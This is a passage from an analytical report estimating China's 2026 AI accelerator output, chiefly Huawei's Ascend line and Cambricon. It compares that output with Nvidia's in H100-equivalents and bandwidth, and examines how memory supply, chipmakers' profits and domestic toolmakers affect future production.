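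Patel and colleagues were much more pessimistic about 2026. They predicted that without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends than in 2025, because they expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year. Epoch AI's estimate includes some foreign HBM left for 2026. Patel and colleagues also ruled out slower memory, but Huawei decided to use it. The two forecasts are close for accelerators made with Chinese HBM alone, at up to 300,000 and 240,000.

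The same SemiAnalysis report estimates that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited and all advanced capacity went to Ascends, so the figure is not a forecast. The earlier yield assumptions give almost the same result, since 60,000 wafers a month at seven 910Cs each would make about 5 million a year. Patel and colleagues also write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies a month. But a wafer has room for only 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers would yield at most 1.6 million dies a month even if every die worked. They may have meant millions a year.

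For 2025, they expected SMIC to make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but forecast only 805,000 finished accelerators, even counting those with TSMC dies.

Plans need particular caution because companies announce them long before they have the parts. At its September 2026 event, Huawei brought the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, according to Peddie, even though it couldn't meet demand for its existing products.

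Even by the high estimates, Huawei makes far fewer accelerators than Nvidia. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's sales at 4.5 million accelerators in 2025 and its output at 5.9 million in 2026, about four times Huawei's.

### Cambricon and the smaller designers

Huawei's Chinese competitors probably add a few hundred thousand accelerators, but none of the public figures for 2026 is a count. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon wants to deliver 500,000 in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its large Siyuan 590 and 690 processors. Estimates of its 2025 volume range from 116,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon's Q1 revenue hits 423 million*) to 142,000 (Goldman Sachs's expectation, cited in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*). The company would have to multiply its output by roughly three and a half to four in a year. Demand should not be the problem, since ByteDance alone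 has reportedly ordered 200,000 chips in advance, according to TrendForce.

Cambricon's revenue has grown more slowly than that. 郑 (2026) reports in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 3.53 billion yuan (about $530 million), up 104% from a year earlier and a record since the company's stock market listing. Sales fell short of expectations, which Popa linked to tighter chip supply, but they still rose 13.5% from the second quarter, after a 7.8% rise in the quarter before. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Chipmaker Cambricon's Breakneck Growth Starts to Slow* (2026) attributed that earlier slowdown to supply constraints and competition from other Chinese firms.

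Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months was 9.53 billion yuan. To meet its target of 13.5 billion for the year, it needs 3.97 billion in the fourth quarter, 12.5% more than in the third. That seems within reach, but meeting the target wouldn't necessarily mean shipping 500,000 units. With that many units, average revenue would be 27,000 yuan (about $4,000) each, half of Huawei's implied average of $8,000. At Huawei's average, the same revenue would correspond to about 250,000 units. Cambricon's smaller chips may well be cheap, so the true number could be anywhere between 250,000 and 500,000.

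*明年芯片出货超100万颗？* (可, 2026) reports that investors asked Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, in October about talk of a million chips in 2027. Chen replied that the company had never given such a figure, and he did not disclose any shipments.

Cambricon's inventory rose from 4.94 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.67 billion in September 2026. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) takes this and a fourfold increase in advance payments to suppliers as a sign that the company is securing production capacity. Inventory can also build up when a designer has plenty of one component but must wait for another. Cambricon wrote down its stock by 502 million yuan in nine months, mainly for ageing materials it had bought as a reserve. The inventory total does not show how much of the rest is memory, bare dies or finished accelerators.

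Most of the other designers publish revenue but not units. The figures in the table come from 中国证券报 and from Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).

| Designer | Period in 2026 | Revenue, billion yuan | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | January–September | 14.96 | 58% |
| MetaX | January–September, forecast | 2.54–3.11 | 106–151% |
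| Moore Threads | January–June | – | 147% |
| Enflame | January–June, forecast | – | 259–289% |

Hygon has the highest revenue of these companies, but it also sells ordinary server processors, so its total revenue is a poor measure of its accelerator sales. MetaX is growing quickly from a low base. At $8,000 per unit, its nine-month revenue would equal only about 50,000 accelerators. Biren, another designer, tripled its revenue in 2025. Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin supply chips to their parent companies, so counting only external sales would miss part of their output.

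Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI computing output. If its competitors' chips were as powerful on average as Huawei's, the remaining 20% would be about 375,000 units in total. Cambricon's target alone exceeds that, so either many of its chips are much weaker than Huawei's, or the company will miss its target, or Huawei's share is below 80%.

These companies also compete for the same wafers. TrendForce lists Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, T-Head and Kunlunxin as customers for SMIC's N+2 process, and sees little room for SMIC to expand because it has trouble importing machines and spare parts. The companies' sales targets therefore can't be added together, since an extra wafer for one company may leave fewer for the others.

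### Chip output and accelerators side by side

China's total chip output and Huawei's accelerator output have both risen in every year with estimates. In the table, the accelerator figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Patel and colleagues, and the 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI. The chip total for 2026 is a projection from the January–October pace.

| Year | Official IC output, billion | Change | Huawei accelerators | Change |
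|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 351 | – | No comparable estimate | – |
| 2024 | 451 | 28% | 507,000 | – |
| 2025 | 484 | 7% | 805,000 | 59% |
| 2026 | about 597 | 23% | 1.5 million | 86% |

The correlation between the two series from 2024 to 2026 is 0.997, but this means very little. Almost any two quantities that both rise two years in a row will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated.

Accelerators are far too few to explain the growth in chip output. The reverse effect is harder to rule out, since more factories might make accelerators easier to produce, but the details don't fit a simple version of this idea. In 2025, the published chip total rose by only 7%, while accelerator output rose by 59%. Huawei had bought TSMC dies and Samsung memory in 2024, so it could have made most of those accelerators even if Chinese fabs had not grown at all.

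Huawei's output rises in 2026 only because of the 950PR. Without it, output would fall from about 800,000 to 750,000. If the 950PR's memory comes from CXMT, growth in ordinary Chinese DRAM helped, but the official total does not separate that memory from card chips and microcontrollers. Total chip output and accelerator output also respond to the same pressures. Demand for AI raises sales of power-management chips as well as accelerators, and export controls encourage Chinese buyers to choose Chinese suppliers for both.

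### Figures that follow accelerator supply more closely

Wafer starts for HBM are the most direct measure of the stage that limits Huawei's best accelerators. Together with yield, they would show how many 950DTs Huawei can make from Chinese parts about five months later. But CXMT publishes neither, and outside estimates of its yield for late 2026 range from 25 to 40%. HBM wafer starts in China also exclude foreign memory and the substitute used in the 950PR, which together account for 84% of the 1.5 million accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate.

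Advanced wafer starts at SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei's own fabs set the upper limit for Chinese logic dies. They are a weak measure of accelerator output mainly because phone processors use the same lines. Patel and colleagues believe SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. The same number of wafers can therefore yield very different numbers of accelerators, depending on what SMIC makes and how many dies work.

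Imports of chipmaking machines give an earlier warning, because a fab has to install and adjust them before it can raise output. Orders for Besi's packaging machines reached a record €250 million in the last quarter of 2025, more than twice the level a year earlier, and China's share of its sales was rising. But buyers can store machines before using them. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT stockpiled years' worth in 2024, and restricted machines can reach China through third countries, in which case trade data would show the wrong destination. Trade data also leave out Chinese-made machines and don't show whether a buyer will use an imported one for 28 nm or 7 nm chips.

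A teardown is often the only way for outsiders to learn who made an accelerator's parts. TechInsights' teardown of the 910C found foreign dies and memory that Chinese production figures would not have shown. A teardown of the 950DT would be useful next, since Huawei does not name the supplier of its HBM. But a few samples are not enough to determine how many accelerators contain the same parts, and Huawei may change suppliers after those samples are made.

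Chip designers publish accounts every quarter, and these cover products that customers have bought. The main difficulty in using them to estimate chip shipments is that prices change. Cambricon was among the companies that raised prices by 20 to 50% in September 2026. If its average price were 20% higher in the fourth quarter than in the third, it could meet its annual revenue target while shipping 6% fewer chips.

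The problem is worse for memory makers. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was seven times that of a year earlier, and its chief executive credited both greater capacity and higher DRAM prices (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Huawei, which makes most of China's accelerators, is not publicly listed, so investors cannot question its management about shipments and inventory as they did Cambricon's.

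## From the number of accelerators to computing power

Counting accelerators can also mislead because their performance differs so much. Nvidia's B300, one of its main products in 2026, performs 4.5 times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as Huawei's Ascend 950. It reads its memory twice as fast as the 950DT version of the Huawei chip and five times as fast as the 950PR version. In 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia, but they will provide less than 4% as much computing power.

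### The H100-equivalent

To add up different chips, analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022:

H100-equivalents = number of accelerators × peak rate of each ÷ peak rate of an H100

The rates are for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), a format common in AI. An H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion such operations per second, or 1,979 teraflops (TFLOPS). The Ascend 950 reaches about 1,000, so each one counts as

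1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.51 H100-equivalents

The B300 has a peak of 2,250 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) notes that this generation is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. That makes

4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 2.27 H100-equivalents

The older Ascend 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit rates. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that a system of 384 of these accelerators provides 300,000 TFLOPS. Each accelerator therefore provides 781 TFLOPS, compared with 989 for an H100, and counts as 0.79 of an H100.

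Applying these values to the 1.5 million accelerators estimated for 2026 reproduces Epoch AI's total:

| Accelerator | Units | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | about 880,000 |

The older 910C counts for more computing power than the newer 950 because it has two-thirds more logic silicon, so Huawei's computing output is growing more slowly than its unit count. An earlier Epoch AI article, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, rates the single-die 910B at a third of an H100. At that rating, the 805,000 accelerators that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2025 come to about 570,000 H100-equivalents. Units would grow by 86% in 2026, but computing power by only about 55%.

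The true total may be slightly lower. According to Huawei's white paper, as summarised by Lockwood, the 950PR comes in two versions with 919 and 804 TFLOPS, both below the advertised 1,000. Using these figures would reduce Huawei's total by 3 to 8%.

### Nvidia's lead in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators will provide about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, an average of 3.9 each. That average is well above the value for a B300 because the total also includes Rubin, Nvidia's much faster new generation. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are 3.8% of Nvidia's total, and the share is at most 6% across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

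These figures cover only Huawei and Nvidia. If Huawei accounts for 80% of China's AI computing output, all Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, still less than 5% of Nvidia's total. The United States has other designers too, including Google and AMD.

The size of Nvidia's lead also depends on the number format. A B300 is 4.5 times as fast as an Ascend 950 when both use 8-bit numbers, and 6.75 times as fast when both use 4-bit numbers, which some models use to answer users more cheaply. Two correct comparisons can therefore give different ratios if they use different formats.

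### How the gap moves from memory to performance

Only 240,000 of Huawei's accelerators would use Chinese-made HBM. They equal about 120,000 H100s, so Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large. Epoch AI splits this gap into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

Usable HBM is the memory that ends up in working accelerators, so this factor covers both the number of memory wafers and the losses in stacking and packaging. The table shows how many times larger Nvidia's figure is in each case. The same method works for memory bandwidth.

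| Nvidia's lead over Huawei's output with Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 | about 100 |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

In 2026 most of the gap comes from memory supply. Nvidia's B300 has 4.5 times the computing power of Huawei's 96-gigabyte 950DT but also three times the memory, so it has only 1.5 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Rubin raises Nvidia's average computing power per gigabyte to 2.7 times Huawei's.

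By 2028 Chinese memory makers should have much more HBM capacity and better yields, which narrows the first gap to 11-fold. The second gap widens, partly because Nvidia will have moved mainly to Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to be nearly three times as fast as a B300 with about the same amount of memory. It also widens because Huawei will add memory faster than computing power. Its Ascend 960 should have twice the computing power of a 950DT but up to three times the memory of the 96-gigabyte version.

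If Huawei had as much usable HBM as Nvidia, it could produce 37% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 (1 ÷ 2.7) but only 11% in 2028 (1 ÷ 9). Memory would still limit how many accelerators Huawei could finish in 2028, but more memory would close less of the gap with Nvidia than in 2026.

Smuggling HBM would still leave Huawei's output far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's.

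### When memory bandwidth is the better measure

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on total bandwidth than on computing power. In 2026, its accelerators with Chinese HBM have a total bandwidth equal to 1.4% of Nvidia's, but only about 0.5% as much computing power. In 2028, the figures are 3.2% and about 1%. All 1.5 million Huawei accelerators together have about four times the bandwidth of the 240,000 with Chinese HBM, so Huawei's total bandwidth in 2026 would be between 5 and 6% of Nvidia's if all of them were counted.

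The 950PR's share of Huawei's total depends on the measure used. It makes up half of the units and 43% of the H100-equivalents, but only 31% of the bandwidth.

Bandwidth is the better measure for generating answers, whether for users or in reinforcement learning. Arithmetic matters more for reading prompts and for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Huawei's accelerators may therefore be more competitive for buyers who mainly serve users than they appear when measured in H100-equivalents. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two provide the same bandwidth per dollar.

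### Can larger systems make up for weaker chips?

Because its chips are weaker, Huawei links more of them together. Large models need many accelerators that constantly exchange data, and slow links leave the accelerators idle. TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair* quotes an assessment by SemiAnalysis that Huawei's chips were a generation behind but its CloudMatrix 384 system was a generation ahead of Nvidia's and AMD's products.

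The table lists the largest group of accelerators that each system connects with its fastest network. The speeds, compiled by Epoch AI, are for data leaving one accelerator.

| System | Accelerators | Link speed, TB/s | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Up to 8,192 | 1.0 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL72, Blackwell | 72 | 0.9 | Shipping |
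| Nvidia NVL72, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 | Second half of 2026 |

Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of these systems with the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all were full-size, they would contain more than 384,000 accelerators.

However, linking accelerators adds no arithmetic capacity. It can only raise the share of their peak rate that customers use. Even if Nvidia's customers used 30% of the peak and Huawei's used all of it, Nvidia's 2026 output would do almost eight times as much work as Huawei's.

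Xu said in 2025 that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming Rubin system. Huawei's system has 8,192 accelerators and Nvidia's has 72, or 144 if each die counts separately, as Xu counted them. By the count of 72, Huawei uses 114 times as many accelerators for 6.7 times the computing power, which implies that each Rubin is about 17 times as fast as a 950DT. A full SuperPoD would use 2.6% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

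The larger system, the SuperPoD, also has a weaker network than its link speeds suggest. In the CloudMatrix 384 and in Nvidia's racks, all accelerators can send data at full speed at the same time. The SuperPoD has eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 accelerators in each rack. Each accelerator can send data into the network at 1.0 TB/s, but traffic to distant racks shares links and may have to wait. Huawei does not publish the figures needed to judge how much this matters.

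The systems shown so far have been smaller. A demonstration system planned for a conference in Jinan in October had 1,024 accelerators, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). Huawei also reduced its plans for the next generation, from a system with 15,488 Ascend 960s, announced in 2025, to one with 4,096, presented in September 2026.

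More chips and optical links also need more electricity. The CloudMatrix 384 draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia GB200 systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei's system delivers 300,000 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, compared with about 180,000 for a GB200 rack, so it uses more than twice as much energy per operation.

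Newer hardware should reduce this disadvantage. TechNode reports that new optical parts in the Ascend 960 system save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 130 watts per accelerator. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300, and a 910C about three times as much. This estimate comes from a model of the hardware, and there seem to be no independent measurements of large 950DT systems yet. Huawei's cloud business began selling overseas access to Ascend 950 clusters only on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

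### What users have achieved on Ascend

Software can make a large difference to how much computing power accelerators deliver. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 910Cs. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that the published training recipe used 11.67% of the accelerators' peak rate for the model's own calculations, and that better division of the work and faster low-level code raised this to 34.22%.

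The team's measurements offer evidence both for and against large systems. Communication took up 52% of the running time of the accelerators' programs. But the traffic from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, accounted for less than 8% of the total. The team credits Huawei's fast links for keeping this share low.

A high percentage does not make a chip fast. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pretraining run on B300s that reached only 21%. In absolute terms:

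- 34.22% of 781 TFLOPS = 267 TFLOPS for each 910C
- 21% of 2,250 TFLOPS = 473 TFLOPS for each B300

The B300s still did 1.8 times as much useful work per accelerator. The two teams trained different models at different stages, so this is only a rough comparison.

*HyperParallel-FSDP*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Huawei, reports a training run of a 505-billion-parameter model that processed 421,000 tokens per second on 384 Ascend accelerators. Keeping most traffic inside one system reduced the communication needed to share the model's parameters to 2.9% of the time. Links between systems are about ten times slower, so larger runs are harder. Transfer speeds on Nvidia's systems fall by a similar factor, about nine, when data leaves a rack.

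The largest reported run on Chinese accelerators is LongCat-2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan, which used more than 50,000 of them. A common estimate of the work required is

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

LongCat uses an average of 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, so its training took about 10²⁵ operations. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude from Meituan's description that the accelerators were probably 910Bs or similar, and that the final run could have taken about 33 days. Meituan reports that it never had to return the run to an earlier state, but has not published the run's duration, failure rate or share of peak performance achieved.

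According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. As of September 2026, analysts said that Chinese companies still often relied on American chips for training (AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026)).

Running models for users can also take a lot of extra work. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, ran two DeepSeek-based models on 16 Ascend 910s. This required twelve changes to Huawei's software, and Yu had to switch off several features meant to speed up the models because those features gave wrong results or crashed. Hardware faults repeatedly stopped the service under heavy load. The models eventually produced correct answers, so these problems took up time and reduced speed but didn't lower quality.

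Speed tests give conflicting results. DeepSeek researchers found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. That is about three-quarters of the performance its peak rate suggests. But Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* reports that each accelerator in a CloudMatrix 384 generates 1,943 tokens per second, more than an H100 with a similar load. The larger system and the software written for it may explain the better result.

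Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs when answering users, and eight to ten when training a leading model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly uses a ratio of four to one. The training estimate is about twice the ratio of the chips' peak FP8 rates because large Ascend clusters lose more time to communication and failures.

Huawei's software may improve quickly. Nvidia chips are scarce, so Chinese AI companies have a strong reason to find and fix the software's faults. DeepSeek has released tools that let developers use the same code on Nvidia and Ascend hardware, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). The 950 also supports a programming style similar to Nvidia's, which should make existing programs easier to transfer. But the developer community is still small, with 5,270 active developers a month by Huawei's count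 (AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026)).

### Forecasts to 2030 and what could overturn them

Epoch AI also calculates an optimistic case for 2030. It assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The estimate is rough because it is based on the Ascend 980, an accelerator for which Huawei has not published specifications.

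Easier access to foreign memory could change the outlook sooner. Patel and colleagues thought 5 million 910Cs were possible in 2026 with unlimited memory and all of SMIC's advanced capacity. Those chips would provide about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output. In a highly optimistic scenario from the Council on Foreign Relations, reported by TrendForce, Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027. If all were Ascend 960s, they would also provide about 4 million H100-equivalents. Both totals are more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 but far below Nvidia's output.

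The early launch of the Ascend 960 may help less than it seems, because each chip uses more HBM. The training version, now due in the first quarter of 2027, would finally match the H100's arithmetic rate. But a given supply of HBM would provide a fifth to a third less computing power in 960s than in 96-gigabyte 950DTs. Huawei would gain more from the 960 if it also offered a version with less memory.

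Problems at Nvidia could narrow the gap too. Its denser Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly slipped to 2028, and the memory shortage may force Nvidia to redesign them. New methods that need less memory bandwidth would make accelerators like the 950PR more useful, though Nvidia's customers could use them too. Huawei could also catch up faster if it gained access to a better manufacturing process or could stack logic in its accelerators before 2030.

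Even with a small share of world output, China could train competitive models by concentrating its accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 950DTs could pretrain a model on the scale of Kimi K3, one of China's strongest, in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. Huawei's estimated 950DT output for 2026 would be enough for six clusters of that size, if the memory arrives in time. But the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop a model, and the same accelerators would also have to run models for users.

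## How wider chip output helps or hinders accelerators indirectly

Accelerators are only a few of every million chips China makes, but the factories that make the rest might help increase accelerator output. Xiang Ligang, president of an industry institute in Beijing, argues that the whole supply chain is growing together, from design and equipment to packaging and materials (Ma, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, 2026). The table lists the ways this growth could help, with rough estimates of how long each would take.

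| Benefit of wider output | What it could provide | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM for accelerators | Memory for chips such as the 950PR | Months |
| Supporting chips | Power and control parts for boards and servers | Months |
| Profits | New lines for logic, HBM and packaging | Two to three years |
| Experience with DRAM | More HBM, with better yields | Several years |
| Orders for Chinese toolmakers | Machines that export controls cannot block | Several years, longer for lithography |

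### Ordinary memory in accelerators

The 950PR is the best evidence for Xiang's view. Epoch AI thinks CXMT made enough LPDDR to equip hundreds of thousands of these accelerators in 2026, which no Chinese factory could have done with HBM.

Huawei appears to have been using this memory on a large scale already in the first half of 2026. According to Zhang, the market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in that period. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's foreign HBM is enough for only 430,000 910Cs for the whole year. At least 142,000 of the shipped units were therefore probably 950PRs, unless Huawei delivered them from 2025 stock.

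However, the 950PR needs only a small part of CXMT's capacity. With the 67 mm² dies and 90% yield given earlier for DDR5, a wafer provides about 1,750 gigabytes of usable memory. If LPDDR is similar and a fifth of packages fail, making 750,000 accelerators a year with 128 gigabytes each takes about 5,700 wafers a month. That is 2% of the 280,000 that CXMT could process at the end of 2025. Huawei benefited from having a Chinese DRAM industry, but it could have built the 950PR even if that industry had stopped growing.

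### Do profits pay for advanced lines?

SMIC earns too little to pay for its own expansion. In the third quarter of 2025, it earned a profit of $191.8 million on revenue of $2.38 billion (TrendForce, *SMIC Posts 29% Year-on-Year Jump in Q3 Profit*, 2025). Its capital spending that quarter was $2.4 billion (Pan and Goh, *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*), more than twelve times its profit.

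Profit understates the money available, because depreciation lowers profit without using cash. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC made an operating profit of $710 million after $946 million of depreciation and amortisation in its cost of sales, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). The two add up to $1.66 billion, about 70% of what the company spent on equipment and buildings in the same quarter of 2025. Operating cash flow had halved since the previous quarter, and net debt had risen.

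State funds have covered much of the gap. In 2020, two of them agreed to invest $2.25 billion in the Shanghai subsidiary that runs SMIC's most advanced lines, which reduced SMIC's stake to 38.5%. Mature production may still help by making lenders more confident in SMIC, but SMIC doesn't report profits by node, so outsiders can't tell whether mature lines subsidise the advanced ones.

By contrast, a shortage of money does not limit CXMT's HBM production. *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* (Li, 2026) gives the company's expected net profit for the first nine months of 2026 as 131 to 132.5 billion yuan. At that rate, CXMT would earn the 17.1 billion yuan cost of its HBM stacking plant in a little over five weeks.

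CXMT needed patient investors to get this far. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, found that state investors from the city of Hefei provided 80% of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase in 2016. Even after its first annual profit in 2025, CXMT had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan. It also received money from Anhui province and the national chip fund, according to TrendForce.

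According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO*, CXMT planned to spend 13 billion yuan from its share listing on upgrading its DRAM technology, 9 billion on research into future DRAM and 7.5 billion on production lines. The plans included no HBM project. However, the listing raised about 28 billion yuan more, which CXMT described only as working capital, so some of it could still go to HBM.

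Most of these profits come from high prices, not from growing output. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT shipped 11% more bits of memory in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose by 57%. Higher prices therefore account for about four-fifths of the growth in revenue. CXMT's gross margin was −113% in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it had reached 89.5%, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026).

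If new factories ended the memory shortage, prices would fall and much of this profit would disappear. That could hurt CXMT more than its competitors, since each bit of DDR5 costs it over 30% more to make. SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* describes how earlier DRAM makers with weak sales could not afford the next process, fell further behind on cost and often went bankrupt. CXMT may avoid this, but only if it invests its profits from the current boom before prices fall.

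So far, profits in the wider industry have grown much faster than investment. Listed Chinese chip companies earned 99% more in the first half of 2026 but raised research spending by only 13.4%, according to Xinhua. Investment in chip manufacturing rose 11.5% from January to July. Investment may grow further, since Goldman Sachs expects annual capital spending on chips in China to reach $82 billion by 2030, 79% more than it forecast a year ago, as Zhang and Qi report. A new fab funded by a company's 2026 profits would add almost no accelerators before 2028.

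### What toolmakers learn from mature factories

Naura and AMEC, two of China's largest toolmakers, sell etching and deposition machines. Both mature and advanced lines use such machines, so a toolmaker can find many faults at a 28 nm fab before it supplies a 7 nm one. Government policy strengthens this effect. Reuters reported in December 2025 that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, though the requirements were looser for advanced lines.

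The benefit differs greatly by type of machine. Chinese brokers' estimates from around 2024 vary widely but broadly agree on the ranking. Chinese firms supplied well over half of the machines that remove photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. Their share was somewhere between 20 and 60% for etching and cleaning, under 10% for inspection and about 1% for lithography. These figures cover the whole Chinese market, and Chinese firms' share is probably lower on 7 nm lines.

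AMEC's history shows that a toolmaker can learn from both mature fabs and leading-edge manufacturers. Its machines for etching vias, the vertical holes that carry connections through a chip, were used early on in packaging image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors. HBM and interposers need similar holes. But AMEC also supplied etching machines for TSMC's 7 nm lines, where it could learn directly from a leading manufacturer. SiCarrier depends even less on mature fabs, because Huawei created it to replace the foreign machines Huawei could no longer buy.

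In lithography, Chinese experience has not yet led to the machines that 7 nm production needs. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main maker of lithography machines, exhibited a model of a new "dry" scanner in November 2026. Unlike an immersion scanner, it has no water between lens and wafer, which limits the numerical aperture to about 0.93. Even with 193 nm light, the closest line spacing it could print in one exposure would be

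2 × 0.25 × 193 ÷ 0.93 = 104 nm

An immersion scanner has a limit of 71 nm, and a typical 28 nm process already needs 90 nm. The new machine could still print the coarser layers of an advanced chip.

According to Ma, the company reports that its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on the production lines of leading Chinese manufacturers. If this counts each pass through a machine, the total is modest. SMIC alone sold the equivalent of 1.35 million 300 mm wafers in the third quarter of 2026, which would have needed 27 million passes at 20 exposures each.

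Growth in mature chip output doesn't automatically bring Chinese toolmakers more orders either. Mature fabs can still import most of what they need, and managers who want high yields have good reason to choose proven foreign machines. Export controls and the purchasing rule probably help Chinese toolmakers more than output growth alone does.

### Does a large DRAM industry lead to HBM?

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron had each made ordinary DRAM for about 30 years or more before they produced HBM, but the delay is weak evidence of how hard HBM was to make, since it did not exist until 2013. A better comparison is the time each company took to go from its first HBM to HBM3E. The capacities in the table are estimates by Wang and colleagues for the end of 2026. The DRAM revenue shares are for the third quarter of 2026 and the HBM shares are for the second quarter.

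| Company | First HBM in volume | First HBM3E in volume | DRAM wafers a month | Share of DRAM revenue | Share of HBM revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 2015 | 2024 | 595,000 | 29% | 50% |
| Samsung | 2016 | 2024 | 720,000 | 38% | 33% |
| Micron | 2020 | 2024 | 385,000 | 21% | 18% |
| CXMT | 2024 | 2026 | 350,000 | 9% | Close to 0% |

CXMT took about two years, compared with four for Micron and eight or nine for the Korean companies. It had the advantage of making a product others had already developed, and it started production with far more defective stacks than the leaders have today.

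The size of a DRAM business is a poor guide to success in HBM. Samsung has more capacity than SK Hynix but sells less HBM. Micron was a large DRAM maker when SK Hynix introduced HBM, but it backed a rival kind of stacked memory and entered the HBM market five years later. CXMT now has almost as much wafer capacity as Micron and hardly any HBM revenue.

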